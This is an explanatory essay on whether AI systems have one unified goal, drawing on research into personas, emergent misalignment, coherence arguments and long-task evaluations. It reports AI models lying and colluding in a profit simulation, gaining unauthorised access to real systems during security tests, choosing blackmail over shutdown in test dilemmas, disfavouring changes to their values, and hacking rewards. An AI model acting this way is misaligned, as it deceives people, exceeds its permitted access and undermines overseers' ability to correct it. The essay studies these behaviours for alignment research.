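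Hägele and colleagues also tested a simpler setting where they knew the goal exactly. They trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks got larger, bias again fell faster than variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the goal sooner than they learned to take a long series of steps towards it without straying.

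Averaging several answers reduces this scatter. If the erratic agent could average four independent bookings, its variance would fall from 3,600 to 900. Tests with o4-mini confirmed this effect, using groups of up to 32 answers. But an agent acting in the world usually can't do this, because actions such as buying a ticket can't be averaged. Errors can therefore build up over a long task unless something corrects them.

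Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their results are good evidence that the models they tested were often unreliable on hard tasks. They are much weaker evidence about whether those models pursue one goal or many, because a system with a single goal can still produce scattered results. A patient whose hand swings wildly while bringing a glass of water to the mouth wants to drink the whole time. Similarly, a language model that guesses at a hard chemistry question may be trying to answer correctly every time.

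Error-incoherence also does not detect the double planner's kind of disunity, because it compares attempts at the same task. With the light off, the double planner heads for the heater every time, so its variance is zero.

A consistent wrong goal also had little opportunity to appear in these experiments. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers and believe the training objectives for such tasks had no serious flaws. They worry that when developers reward the wrong thing, bias will come to dominate as models improve.

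The findings of Hägele and colleagues are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues. Choosing between two outcomes, such as a parrot and a parking fine, takes one short answer, and Hägele and colleagues also found larger models more consistent on short, easy tasks. Neither study followed one model through many kinds of long task to see whether it pursued the same goal in all of them.

### One network, many characters

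A different approach is to ask what the goals would belong to. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a language model as something like an author and the AI assistant as one of its characters. Amodei draws partly on research of this kind in objecting to the picture of a monomaniacal AI.

In pre-training, a network learns to predict how texts continue, and many texts are about people who want things. In one example, Linda asks David, a former colleague, to recommend her for a job that David secretly wants. To continue this story well, the network has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants. It then represents two conflicting goals at once, and we need not attribute either goal to the network itself.

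Later training teaches the network to write as one character, which Marks and colleagues call the Assistant. In their view, this training mostly selects and refines a character from those the network can already portray. To predict the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of character would respond that way.

Betley and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write insecure code when users asked for help with simple programming tasks. In conversations unrelated to programming, the models then began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. According to Marks and colleagues, someone who secretly puts security holes in other people's programs is less likely to be a decent, competent assistant and more likely to be malicious, so the training shifts the model's whole character.

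A simplified calculation shows how a narrow habit could have such a broad effect. Suppose the network initially assigns a 99% probability to the Assistant being decent and 1% to it being malicious. A decent assistant writes insecure code without being asked 1% of the time, and a malicious one does so 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one example of insecure code raises the probability of malice from 1% to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. Real training adjusts weights gradually rather than applying Bayes' rule, but it should shift the network in the same direction.

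The calculation also suggests a remedy, which is to include a user request for insecure code in the training prompt. Decent and malicious assistants are about equally likely to fulfil such a request, so the example is no evidence of malice. When researchers trained models on the same code with these requests in the prompts, the models didn't become broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare training without and with the request to praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

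Evidence from inside the networks supports this account. In GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues found a feature that was active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning this feature up increased the misaligned behaviour that followed narrow training, and turning it down reduced that behaviour. Anthropic also reports that personas in three models differ mainly in how much they resemble an assistant. Consultants and analysts are at the assistant end of this scale, and ghosts and hermits are at the other. Some conversations, such as emotional ones, can move a model away from the assistant end, and its behaviour then becomes less like an assistant's.

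Personas also make it harder to interpret what models write about their goals. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about not revealing "my secret goal of", the model continued with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in its later training encouraged that goal. Paperclips are a standard example in writing about dangerous AI, so the model was probably filling in what a secretly hostile AI would want. When a model claims to have a single overriding goal, the claim may come from text it was trained on.

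The persona account does not easily explain some behaviour. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it was, answered "No", and then corrected itself, which people rarely do. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network tried and failed to portray a consistent character, like an actor given contradictory stage directions. That is plausible, but the account becomes hard to refute if human-like behaviour counts in its favour and other behaviour counts as bad acting. They also warn that the parts of a network that come from pre-training may be easier to interpret with current methods, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

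Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant is the only source of goals. The network might be an agent with its own goals that only plays the Assistant. Or it might run the character as an operating system runs a program, with no goals of its own. If the network is an agent, it could have a single goal even though the characters it plays have many. The behavioural evidence so far can be explained without such an agent, but they don't claim to have ruled it out.

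One part of *Utility Engineering* fits the persona account particularly well. Mazeika and colleagues asked language models about 150 political proposals, and also had one model, Llama 3.3 70B, answer as various American politicians. The simulated politicians' preferences spread from left to right, while the models answering as themselves clustered together. So one network can produce many different rankings, depending on whose answers it is asked to give. The consistent utility function the researchers found for a model is best understood as belonging to the character that normally answers, and it doesn't show that the whole network has one.

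### A goal, a style or neither

Even if a model always played the same character, that character might not have one goal. A solicitor might represent a landlord in the morning and a different landlord's tenant in the afternoon. She is honest, careful and polite with both clients, but she is trying to get one person evicted and to keep another in their home.

Saying that a language model's one goal is to follow instructions is like saying that a lawyer's one goal is to serve her client. From that goal, we can predict that her efforts will change when her client does, but we can't predict which outcome she will bring about until we know who has hired her. Arguments about an AI protecting one long-term outcome therefore need more than a goal of following instructions.

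A choice about lying can show whether an assistant's honesty is a goal or a style. Suppose an assistant could prevent ten lies by telling one. If its goal is for there to be as few lies as possible, it should tell the lie. If honesty is part of its style, it will refuse, even though more people end up deceived. Both kinds of assistant are honest in ordinary situations, so we couldn't tell them apart from a long record of honest answers.

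Assistants seem to have some preferences about outcomes, including what their own values will be in the future, as well as about how they behave. Marks and colleagues expect that an Assistant which dislikes answering harmful requests will also dislike the prospect of being retrained to answer them. Mazeika and colleagues similarly found that larger models more strongly disfavoured described futures in which their strongest preferences had been reversed. These were only stated choices, and the researchers say they don't show that present models actively resist changes to their values.

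On the other hand, a task can override the usual style. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to maximize profit in a simulated business, it colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations to reduce its costs. It wouldn't have told those lies if a single ranking that put honesty above profit governed everything it did. A single ranking could put profit above honesty, or the model might have treated the simulation as a game in which lying is allowed, as in poker. We would have to see how it behaves with real money, and on tasks other than making a profit, to decide between these explanations.

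Similar behaviour has also occurred outside simulations. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. The models were taking part in security tests without their usual safeguards, and a configuration error had given them access to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents, and one in separate British tests, partly to failures of operational security. It also names two problems with the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

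During such a task, "monomaniacal" is a fair description of the model. But the task came from the test, and nothing in the incidents suggests that the models would have kept pursuing it afterwards. A system can therefore be dangerously single-minded within each task without having a single goal across tasks, as the solicitor would be if she broke into offices for whichever client she had that day.

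A stable persona is therefore more like a consistent style, with some lasting preferences, than a single goal. It would be a single goal only if the model resolved every conflict between those preferences and its current task by one ranking that held in every context. When the persona changes with the conversation, even the style isn't fully consistent.

### How far trained values carry over

We can also learn about unity by changing a model's values in one situation and seeing how it behaves in others. Changing the value of cheese affects the maze planner everywhere, but the double planner only in the light. The further a change spreads, the more likely the model uses the same values in different situations. In emergent misalignment, a harmful change spread widely.

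Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to do the same with good behaviour. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three fictional dilemmas, involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. Anthropic had used dilemmas like these in earlier tests, in which some models chose blackmail over being shut down.

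| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its ethics | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Conversations advising users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The most surprising result is in the last row. The AI was trained on conversations in which it advised people with ethical problems, yet the training carried over to a test in which the AI had the problem and had to act by itself, using tools. Training on dilemmas similar to those in the test took more than 28 times as much text to get the same result.

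The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Before training, the researchers had Claude rewrite each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, barely lower than with no extra training. Kutasov and colleagues think the model learns more from the reasons for good behaviour than from examples of it.

The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs. A large collection of these reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though none of the stories were specifically about blackmail. In related experiments with a smaller model, the benefits of training on constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

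But good results in the dilemmas could be misleading, because training on similar dilemmas improved models' behaviour in the test but not in a broader automated audit. The advice-trained model scored better than the others on the audit's overall measure of misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had received the newer kind of training.

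More recent experience at Anthropic is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the experiments on advice, in which Kutasov and colleagues tried many sets of training data and several worked badly. Their best results show that training can carry over to very different situations, while Lindsey's report concerns how often it does. Lindsey's assessment is probably the better guide to the models of late 2026, because Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on older and smaller models and acknowledge that they have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale.

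Two smaller findings suggest that some of the values from training became attached to a character called Claude, and that the network doesn't always answer as that character. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one of the dilemmas when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. And after training on the constitution, models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", a gap that was still there in Claude Opus 4.5.

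A double planner whose two halves shared some components would behave similarly. Only some of what it learned with the light on would carry over into the dark, and its trainer would have to turn off the light to find out which parts did.

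## Whether greater capability brings goal pursuit and unity

Existing language models pursue the tasks people give them, and there is patchy evidence that one set of values lies behind everything they do. Many people expect this to change as AI becomes more capable. They may mean either that an AI able to finish long tasks will be goal-oriented in the behavioural sense, or that a highly capable AI will have unity, with one consistent ranking of outcomes governing all its behaviour.

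### Why long tasks should require persistence

Soares wrote *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* in 2023 to answer people who had noticed that language models didn't seem to want anything, and who asked when those who had predicted "agents" would change their minds. He replied that the models of the time were also bad at long-horizon tasks, such as large engineering projects, and that the two facts were more or less the same. He argues that long real-world tasks keep producing unforeseen obstacles. A system that switches to a new target at each obstacle won't finish, so one that does finish must keep returning to the same target. Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense" and considers its connection to long-horizon ability almost a tautology.

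In a simple model, a task contains n unforeseen obstacles, and the system gets past each one and back on course with probability q < 1. If the obstacles are independent, its chance of finishing is qⁿ, which falls as the task gets longer and n grows.

| Chance of getting back on course | 10 obstacles | 100 obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A system that goes off task at one obstacle in twenty looks fairly persistent on a short task but almost never finishes a long one with many obstacles. Training that rewards finishing long tasks will therefore reward whatever brings the system back to the task.

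Soares argues in a comment that a system couldn't avoid this by following a plan it wrote in advance, because the plan would be far too big. If a chess opponent has 30 possible replies at each turn, a plan that covers ten turns needs about 6 × 10¹⁴ branches. A plan for scientific research would be even bigger, because a surprising experiment may force a biologist to rethink the subject, and the plan would have to include that rethinking for every possible result. It is much more efficient to keep a reasoner running and let it respond to what happens.

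None of this shows where the system stores its goal. An agent that rereads the instruction "book a ticket to Leeds" before every step may get back on course just as reliably as one with the goal in its weights.

### Goals that come from a prompt

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in a comment on Soares's post that a system might be good at answering "Which action would maximize the expected amount of X?" without wanting X. He would ask the same system the same question about Y. If it answers equally well, it may just be good at predicting the results of actions, and whoever writes the question supplies the goal.

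Christiano thinks this matters because arguments for AI risk depend heavily on people being unable to control or test what an AI wants. But people can control this kind of wanting by changing the prompt. He accused Soares of switching between two meanings of "want". In the first, any system that completes a long task by definition wanted to complete it. In the second, a system that wants something will undermine its developers' safety measures.

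A defender of Soares replied that a goal set by a prompt is still a goal. An AI that wanted only what its prompt told it to want would be very safe, but it would still want things, and Soares's title doesn't mention hidden or uncontrollable wanting. The defender preferred to establish first that doing long tasks is associated with wanting things, and then to argue about whether people will be able to see and control what an AI wants. The defender doubted that they will, given the heavy use of reinforcement learning.

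Christiano and the defender disagree less than they seem to, since both accept that a prompted language model with the right tools can adapt to obstacles. Christiano also expects more powerful systems to be more likely to want something in the sense that matters for risk, particularly reward or something that reliably goes along with it in training. But he connects this to earning high reward in many kinds of situations, and he doesn't think task length is especially important.

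Another commenter described how an AI might complete a long project without wanting the final outcome. A person reviews the AI's work every hour and rates how well it seems to serve a six-month project. The ratings may steer the AI to the end of the project, but they train it to do things that the reviewer will like within the hour. The commenter suggested that corporations often work in a similar way. Someone replied that a corporation's employees do want to satisfy their bosses, who want to satisfy theirs. That is true, but it's a short-term want, and an AI that cares only about the next hour has much less reason to protect a plan for next year. The method may be less effective for some projects, since a reviewer giving hourly ratings can miss strategies that produce results only at the end.

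A different critic, who asked Soares for predictions, predicted that AIs would do long tasks, such as writing novels with foreshadowing, without any general goal-directedness that persisted across situations. The critic gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 AI-written novels would win at least half of blind comparisons with novels picked at random from a typical American bookshop. Conditional on that, the critic gave an 85% chance that an AI as "tool-like" as GPT-4 could write them. Most of the agency would come from scaffolding that repeatedly prompted the model to plan, criticise its plan and carry it out.

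Somebody objected that the disagreement was almost entirely about the word "tool-like", which the prediction didn't define. The prediction's deadline passed a year ago, and the objection still holds. An excellent novel written by an AI would show that the model can keep track of a plot for 400 pages, but not whether it has any goals once the book is finished.

### Tasks that take people 27 hours

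METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task at which its success rate falls to 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that public models have reached a time horizon of 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and it is now doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The weakness that Soares pointed to in 2023 is now much smaller, at least for software.

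Some of these tasks need the persistence he described. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what was tried before. A thousand one-hour maths problems wouldn't count as a long task, because a thousand people could do one each. Success on tasks like debugging is good evidence for Soares's behavioural claim, because the systems that finish them keep working towards the assigned result after repeated setbacks.

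The figure of 27 hours measures a task's difficulty by how long it would take a person. AI agents usually finish several times faster, so the AI may have worked for only a few hours. A 50% success rate can also combine tasks an agent always completes with tasks it always fails. METR found that a GPT-5 agent with a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

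The 27-hour figure is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. But a systematic error as large as the differences between METR's human testers would shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, giving a range of about 12 to 62 hours for the 27-hour figure.

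METR designs most of its tasks to be self-contained, with success criteria that a computer can check, and has found that agents do worse on messier work. Its November update included some tasks that require more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations and that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. We therefore know much less about projects in which an agent must work out what counts as success, such as running a charity for five years.

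These results provide very little evidence about whether models have goals of their own, because the tester assigns the goal each time. METR normally runs a model six times on each task, and each run is independent, so the tests couldn't reveal a goal that lasted from one task to the next. The results are as consistent with the view of the critic who expected models to complete long tasks without cross-situational goals as they are with Soares's view. It would be more informative to interrupt an agent twenty hours into a task, give it an unrelated task with access to the same files, and see whether it found ways to return to the first one.

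METR checks its runs for "reward hacks", in which a model gets credit without doing the job as intended. This is relevant to Christiano's expectation that capable systems will want reward, because a model that hacks its reward is pursuing something close to the score, even though the prompt asked for working software. So a prompt doesn't always supply the whole goal, even within a single task.

Success on long tasks may also be evidence about what happens inside a system. *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform* argues that a system can succeed despite new obstacles only if the intended outcome influences how it chooses its actions. Gillen used to think that language models were useful without having goals, so people could keep using them without worrying that the goals were wrong. Gillen now thinks it was a mistake to expect the same of future models that could do research, because research requires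 goal-directedness "at some level".

This is a strong argument against the idea that models finish long debugging tasks by reflex, since nobody could have trained in a response to every bug. But the words "at some level" are important, because the network would need to represent the goal while it works, but that representation could disappear as soon as the task ends.

### What inconsistent preferences cost

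The usual argument for unity starts from the fact that an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose things it values. This argument does not depend on the length of tasks.

Suppose a ticket-booking agent has £10 and a ticket for the morning train to Leeds. It prefers the evening train to the morning one because it's quieter, the afternoon train to the evening one because it's faster, and the morning train to the afternoon one because it has better coffee. It will pay £1 to exchange any ticket for one it prefers.

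| Trade | Ticket now held | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Morning | £10 |
| Morning ticket and £1 for an evening ticket | Evening | £9 |
| Evening ticket and £1 for an afternoon ticket | Afternoon | £8 |
| Afternoon ticket and £1 for a morning ticket | Morning | £7 |

The agent has its original ticket back and is £3 poorer, and after seven more trades it will have no money left. Philosophers and economists call this a money-pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off by its own standards. No utility function u fits these preferences, because it would need u(evening) > u(morning), u(afternoon) > u(evening) and u(morning) > u(afternoon). Together, these imply that u(morning) is greater than itself.

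According to the coherence argument, which generalises from such cases, an agent that never wastes resources in this way must act as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. A very capable AI would avoid such waste, so on this argument it would be a maximiser. People then imagine it pursuing some outcome with great determination.

Shah objects to the last step because any behaviour, even twitching on the floor, fits some utility function. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, who goes on to argue against his conclusion, explains the objection with a trip to Paris. A traveller who pays to fly there and back ends up in the same place with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited them, because they wanted to see Paris. Likewise, an agent that enjoyed exchanging tickets would have got what it paid for.

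### A force towards coherence

Grace agrees that coherence doesn't logically rule out any behaviour. But she points out that a force can make some behaviours much more likely without making others impossible, and she thinks this force acts on what is inside an agent.

Her example is an assistant that buys a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less than it used to get for $5. An observer could explain this by saying that the assistant likes agreeing to salespeople's offers. But if internally it really does value better memberships and more money, and just weighs them differently in each comparison, then it is giving away money it wants for nothing, which is a reason for it to change.

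Two parked cars illustrate the same point. In one, a couple are enjoying sitting together. In the other, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars stay parked for now, but you would expect only the second to drive off once the argument is over. Shah's proof is about behaviour, so it can't distinguish the two cases.

According to Grace, the pressure can act in three ways: an agent may notice the waste and revise its own preferences, its developers or the training process may revise them, or wasteful agents may lose out to less wasteful ones. She expects the result to be more goal-directed in the ordinary sense. If you would trade anything from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, you will more likely settle on a rate of twelve than start to care about one exact sequence of red and blue. With a steady rate, you stop undoing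 your own trades and make faster progress towards whatever you were collecting.

Grace doesn't conclude that advanced AI must become coherent, because nobody knows how strong the force is. It hasn't made people coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. She mentions the Allais paradox, in which people face two choices:

1. $1 million for certain, or a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
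2. An 11% chance of $1 million, or a 10% chance of $5 million.

Many people take the certain $1 million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that 0.11·u($1 million) is greater than 0.10·u($5 million), and the second implies the reverse. People often stick to both answers even when they understand the problem.

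The pressure on an agent to be consistent should be stronger when inconsistency leaves it worse off. If a language model ranks speed above honesty in one conversation and honesty above speed in another, no trader moves between the two to exploit the difference. Training might penalise a model for undoing its own work during one long task, but it is less likely to make the model's preferences match across unrelated tasks. An AI that managed a company's entire budget for ten years would be under more pressure, since all its purchases would come out of the same account.

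### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes an earlier step in the coherence argument. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he argues that no theorem shows that any agent that doesn't act like an expected-utility maximiser is liable to choose strategies that are worse, by its own preferences, than others it could have chosen. The famous theorems assume conditions such as completeness, which requires the agent, given any two options, to prefer one or be exactly indifferent between them.

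An agent's preferences might have gaps instead. Suppose an agent owns ten crumbs of cheese and prefers ten crumbs to nine, but has no preference between a heater and either amount. This can't be exact indifference, because an agent that valued the heater at exactly ten crumbs would prefer the heater to nine crumbs.

Without a further rule, such an agent could be exploited. It may swap its ten crumbs for the heater and then the heater for nine crumbs, since it has no objection to either swap, and so lose a crumb for nothing. Thornley's answer is that the agent should never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up ten crumbs, the agent then refuses nine and keeps the heater. If its preferences contain no circles, the rule never makes it refuse something it prefers to what it has.

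So an agent can avoid this kind of waste even though no single ranking captures its preferences. What it ends up with depends on the order of the offers, and it has to remember what it has turned down, but a capable AI can handle both. Thornley's argument shows that mathematics doesn't rule out gaps in an advanced AI's preferences, but not that advanced AI will have them. Grace's weaker claim about incentives still has to be judged on its own evidence.

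### Parts with rival goals

Avoiding losses is easier than making every possible gain, and this is where the case for unity is at its best. Imagine a version of the double planner in which both planners are always awake and each can veto any trade. Two offers arrive:

- Five crumbs of cheese in return for one hour of warmth.
- Five hours of warmth in return for one crumb.

The warmth planner vetoes the first offer and the cheese planner vetoes the second. If they had agreed to accept both, they would have gained four crumbs and four hours of warmth. To make such deals routinely, they could adopt a fixed exchange rate, say one crumb for one hour, and accept every trade that yields a net gain at that rate. An agent with a fixed exchange rate has a single utility function, so the two planners will have merged, although each was only pursuing its original goal.

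Parts of an AI with rival goals can also work against each other. The commenter who imagined an AI torn between heavy and light water also considers a version in which one part makes heavy water on Mondays and Tuesdays and another makes light water for the rest of the week. If the AI has 100 tonnes of water and can convert ten tonnes a day, then after a few weeks it will have 20 tonnes of heavy water every Tuesday night and none by Thursday night. It therefore spends four days of every week on work that cancels out. Each part would gain by disabling the other, and if neither can, both would gain from a fixed split of the water that frees those four days. The commenter therefore expects one part to win in many cases, and the parts to merge in most of the others.

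Soares similarly predicts that a fully superintelligent AI will be oriented around a particular goal. He expects it to have removed many of its inconsistencies by then, at least in its behaviour, and guesses that its internal architecture will also end up cleanly organised. *Context-dependent consequentialism* presents a debate about much the same question. One side holds that high capability implies long-term goals that stay the same across contexts, and that context-dependent goals are unstable once the agent reflects on them. The other side agrees that some tasks require some goal-directedness but doubts several of the steps from there to a fixed goal.

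The merging argument requires each part to have information about the other, have goals that extend beyond its own turn, and be able either to disable its rival or to enforce a bargain. The original double planner meets none of these conditions, because each of its planners looks ahead only until the light changes, so it could go on losing crumbs forever. The personas of a language model may be in the same position if they appear in separate conversations with no shared memory. Developers who give a model a long memory and put it in charge of months-long projects will create some of the missing conditions, whether or not they intend to.

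Even a successful merger needn't produce anything like the paperclip maker. The forum user faul sname, in *faul sname's Shortform*, doubts that greater capability inevitably pushes agents towards having one big goal that they pursue without limit. The alternative is a "homeostatic" agent, with several drives that switch on when something gets out of balance. An agent of this kind may look disunited, because it seeks water at one moment and heat at the next, but a single utility function can describe it:

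U = −(w − 10)² − (t − 20)²,

where w is its store of water in litres and t is the temperature in degrees. With 7 litres at 19 degrees, one more litre adds 5 to U and one more degree adds only 1, so it looks for water first. At 10 litres and 20 degrees it stops, and an eleventh litre would make things worse. No money-pump works on this agent, and it has no use for a lake. It might still go to great lengths to make sure that its water never ran out, so a limited goal isn't automatically a safe one.

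### People as a counterexample

Another commenter on Soares's clarification about the "goal slot" objects that people, the only general intelligence we know, seem to remain uncertain about what they want. High intelligence evidently doesn't force a mind to settle on one clear goal, at least not within a lifetime.

In the discussion of long tasks, one person describes human goals in more detail. Some wants, such as food and a comfortable temperature, last from birth. Many others come and go like an apple-pie business in a healthy economy, which opens when pies are profitable and closes when they aren't, with no effort to keep it going. Someone else suggests that these changing wants are only means to more lasting ends, such as money and status. The first person answers that they feel valuable in themselves but still change with experience, like a Go player's sense of an elegant move, and suspects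 that AIs may be more likely to develop wants of this kind than a fixed utility function.

People may also prefer not to be unified. In another forum debate, a sceptic asks an opponent whether they would take a pill that turned them into a maximiser of one simple utility function. Most of us would presumably refuse, because we would lose much of what we care about now. An AI with many changeable values might refuse for the same reason. But the question is partly unfair, because the pill makes values simple as well as consistent. We would be much more tempted by a pill that kept everything we cared about and only stopped us from undoing our own work.

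The opponent replies that an agent could refuse the pill and still build a unified maximiser, as people might be about to do. The sceptic answers that nobody knows how to design a sophisticated maximiser, since developers find their systems through training, which hasn't produced one so far. The opponent says designing one could still become possible within a few years, because someone can always put a capable mind inside a loop that evaluates its plans against a fixed objective, even if the result is inefficient at first.

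People are good evidence that a mind can write symphonies and build reactors without unity, but they are weaker evidence about a system that could inspect and rewrite itself, or that developers could retrain every month. Trends in language models do not settle the question yet either. Larger models rank simple outcomes more consistently, but their mistakes on the hardest questions can become more scattered.

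### Byrnes's forecast

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepts that present language models aren't ruthless. He thinks this is because they aren't consequentialists, meaning agents that choose their actions for the outcomes. Because consequentialism is effective, he expects developers either to move to a different kind of AI that is consequentialist or to find a way to make language models consequentialist.

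If Byrnes is right, Amodei's observations about the humanlike personas of language models are accurate but are little evidence of what comes next. This makes the forecast hard to check in advance, but we can watch whether language models become more ruthless as developers train them harder on long tasks. So far, models that can do 27 hours of skilled work still behave decently in most conversations. But Anthropic partly blamed the break-ins it reported in July 2026 on a willingness to do harm for a narrow task, which is the sort of behavior we would expect if Byrnes is right.

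Byrnes himself supplied the beginnings of the best case against the forecast. In a review of *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, he complained that Soares had ignored three well-known ways in which AIs that do long tasks might not be a disaster:

- An AI could want to complete a long project and also want to act with integrity, and the second want could win whenever they conflict.
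- Its wish to complete the project could work in such a way that turning against people never looks attractive to it, even in new situations.
- People could decide not to build AIs that complete long projects by themselves, and keep humans involved instead.

Byrnes thinks all three are possible in principle but difficult in practice. The first is the most damaging to his later forecast, because it implies that an agent can be effective without being ruthless. An agent needs to care about outcomes to finish a long project, but it can care about other things too. For example, a builder who never bribes inspectors will lose some contracts but still put up many buildings.

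How much such restraint reduces an agent's success depends on how scarce good plans are. If a thousand plans would work and three hundred involve fraud, an honest agent can choose from the other seven hundred, and the best of those is probably almost as good as the best overall. But an honest agent fails if the only workable plan is fraudulent. Competition will therefore favour ruthless AIs mainly where the forbidden plans are much better than the rest and nobody punishes them. Customers, courts and insurers punish many such plans, so a company has good commercial reasons to prefer an agent that books cheap tickets without using stolen cards.

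However, developers and courts can punish only what they detect. A system that chose actions purely for their outcomes would learn to be honest when someone was likely to check, and it would look exactly like an honest system in most tests. So the forecast depends less on how effective consequentialism is than on whether training can produce restraint that holds when nobody is checking. Anthropic's experiments with ethical advice suggest that it sometimes can, but the models in those experiments do much shorter tasks than models of late 2026.
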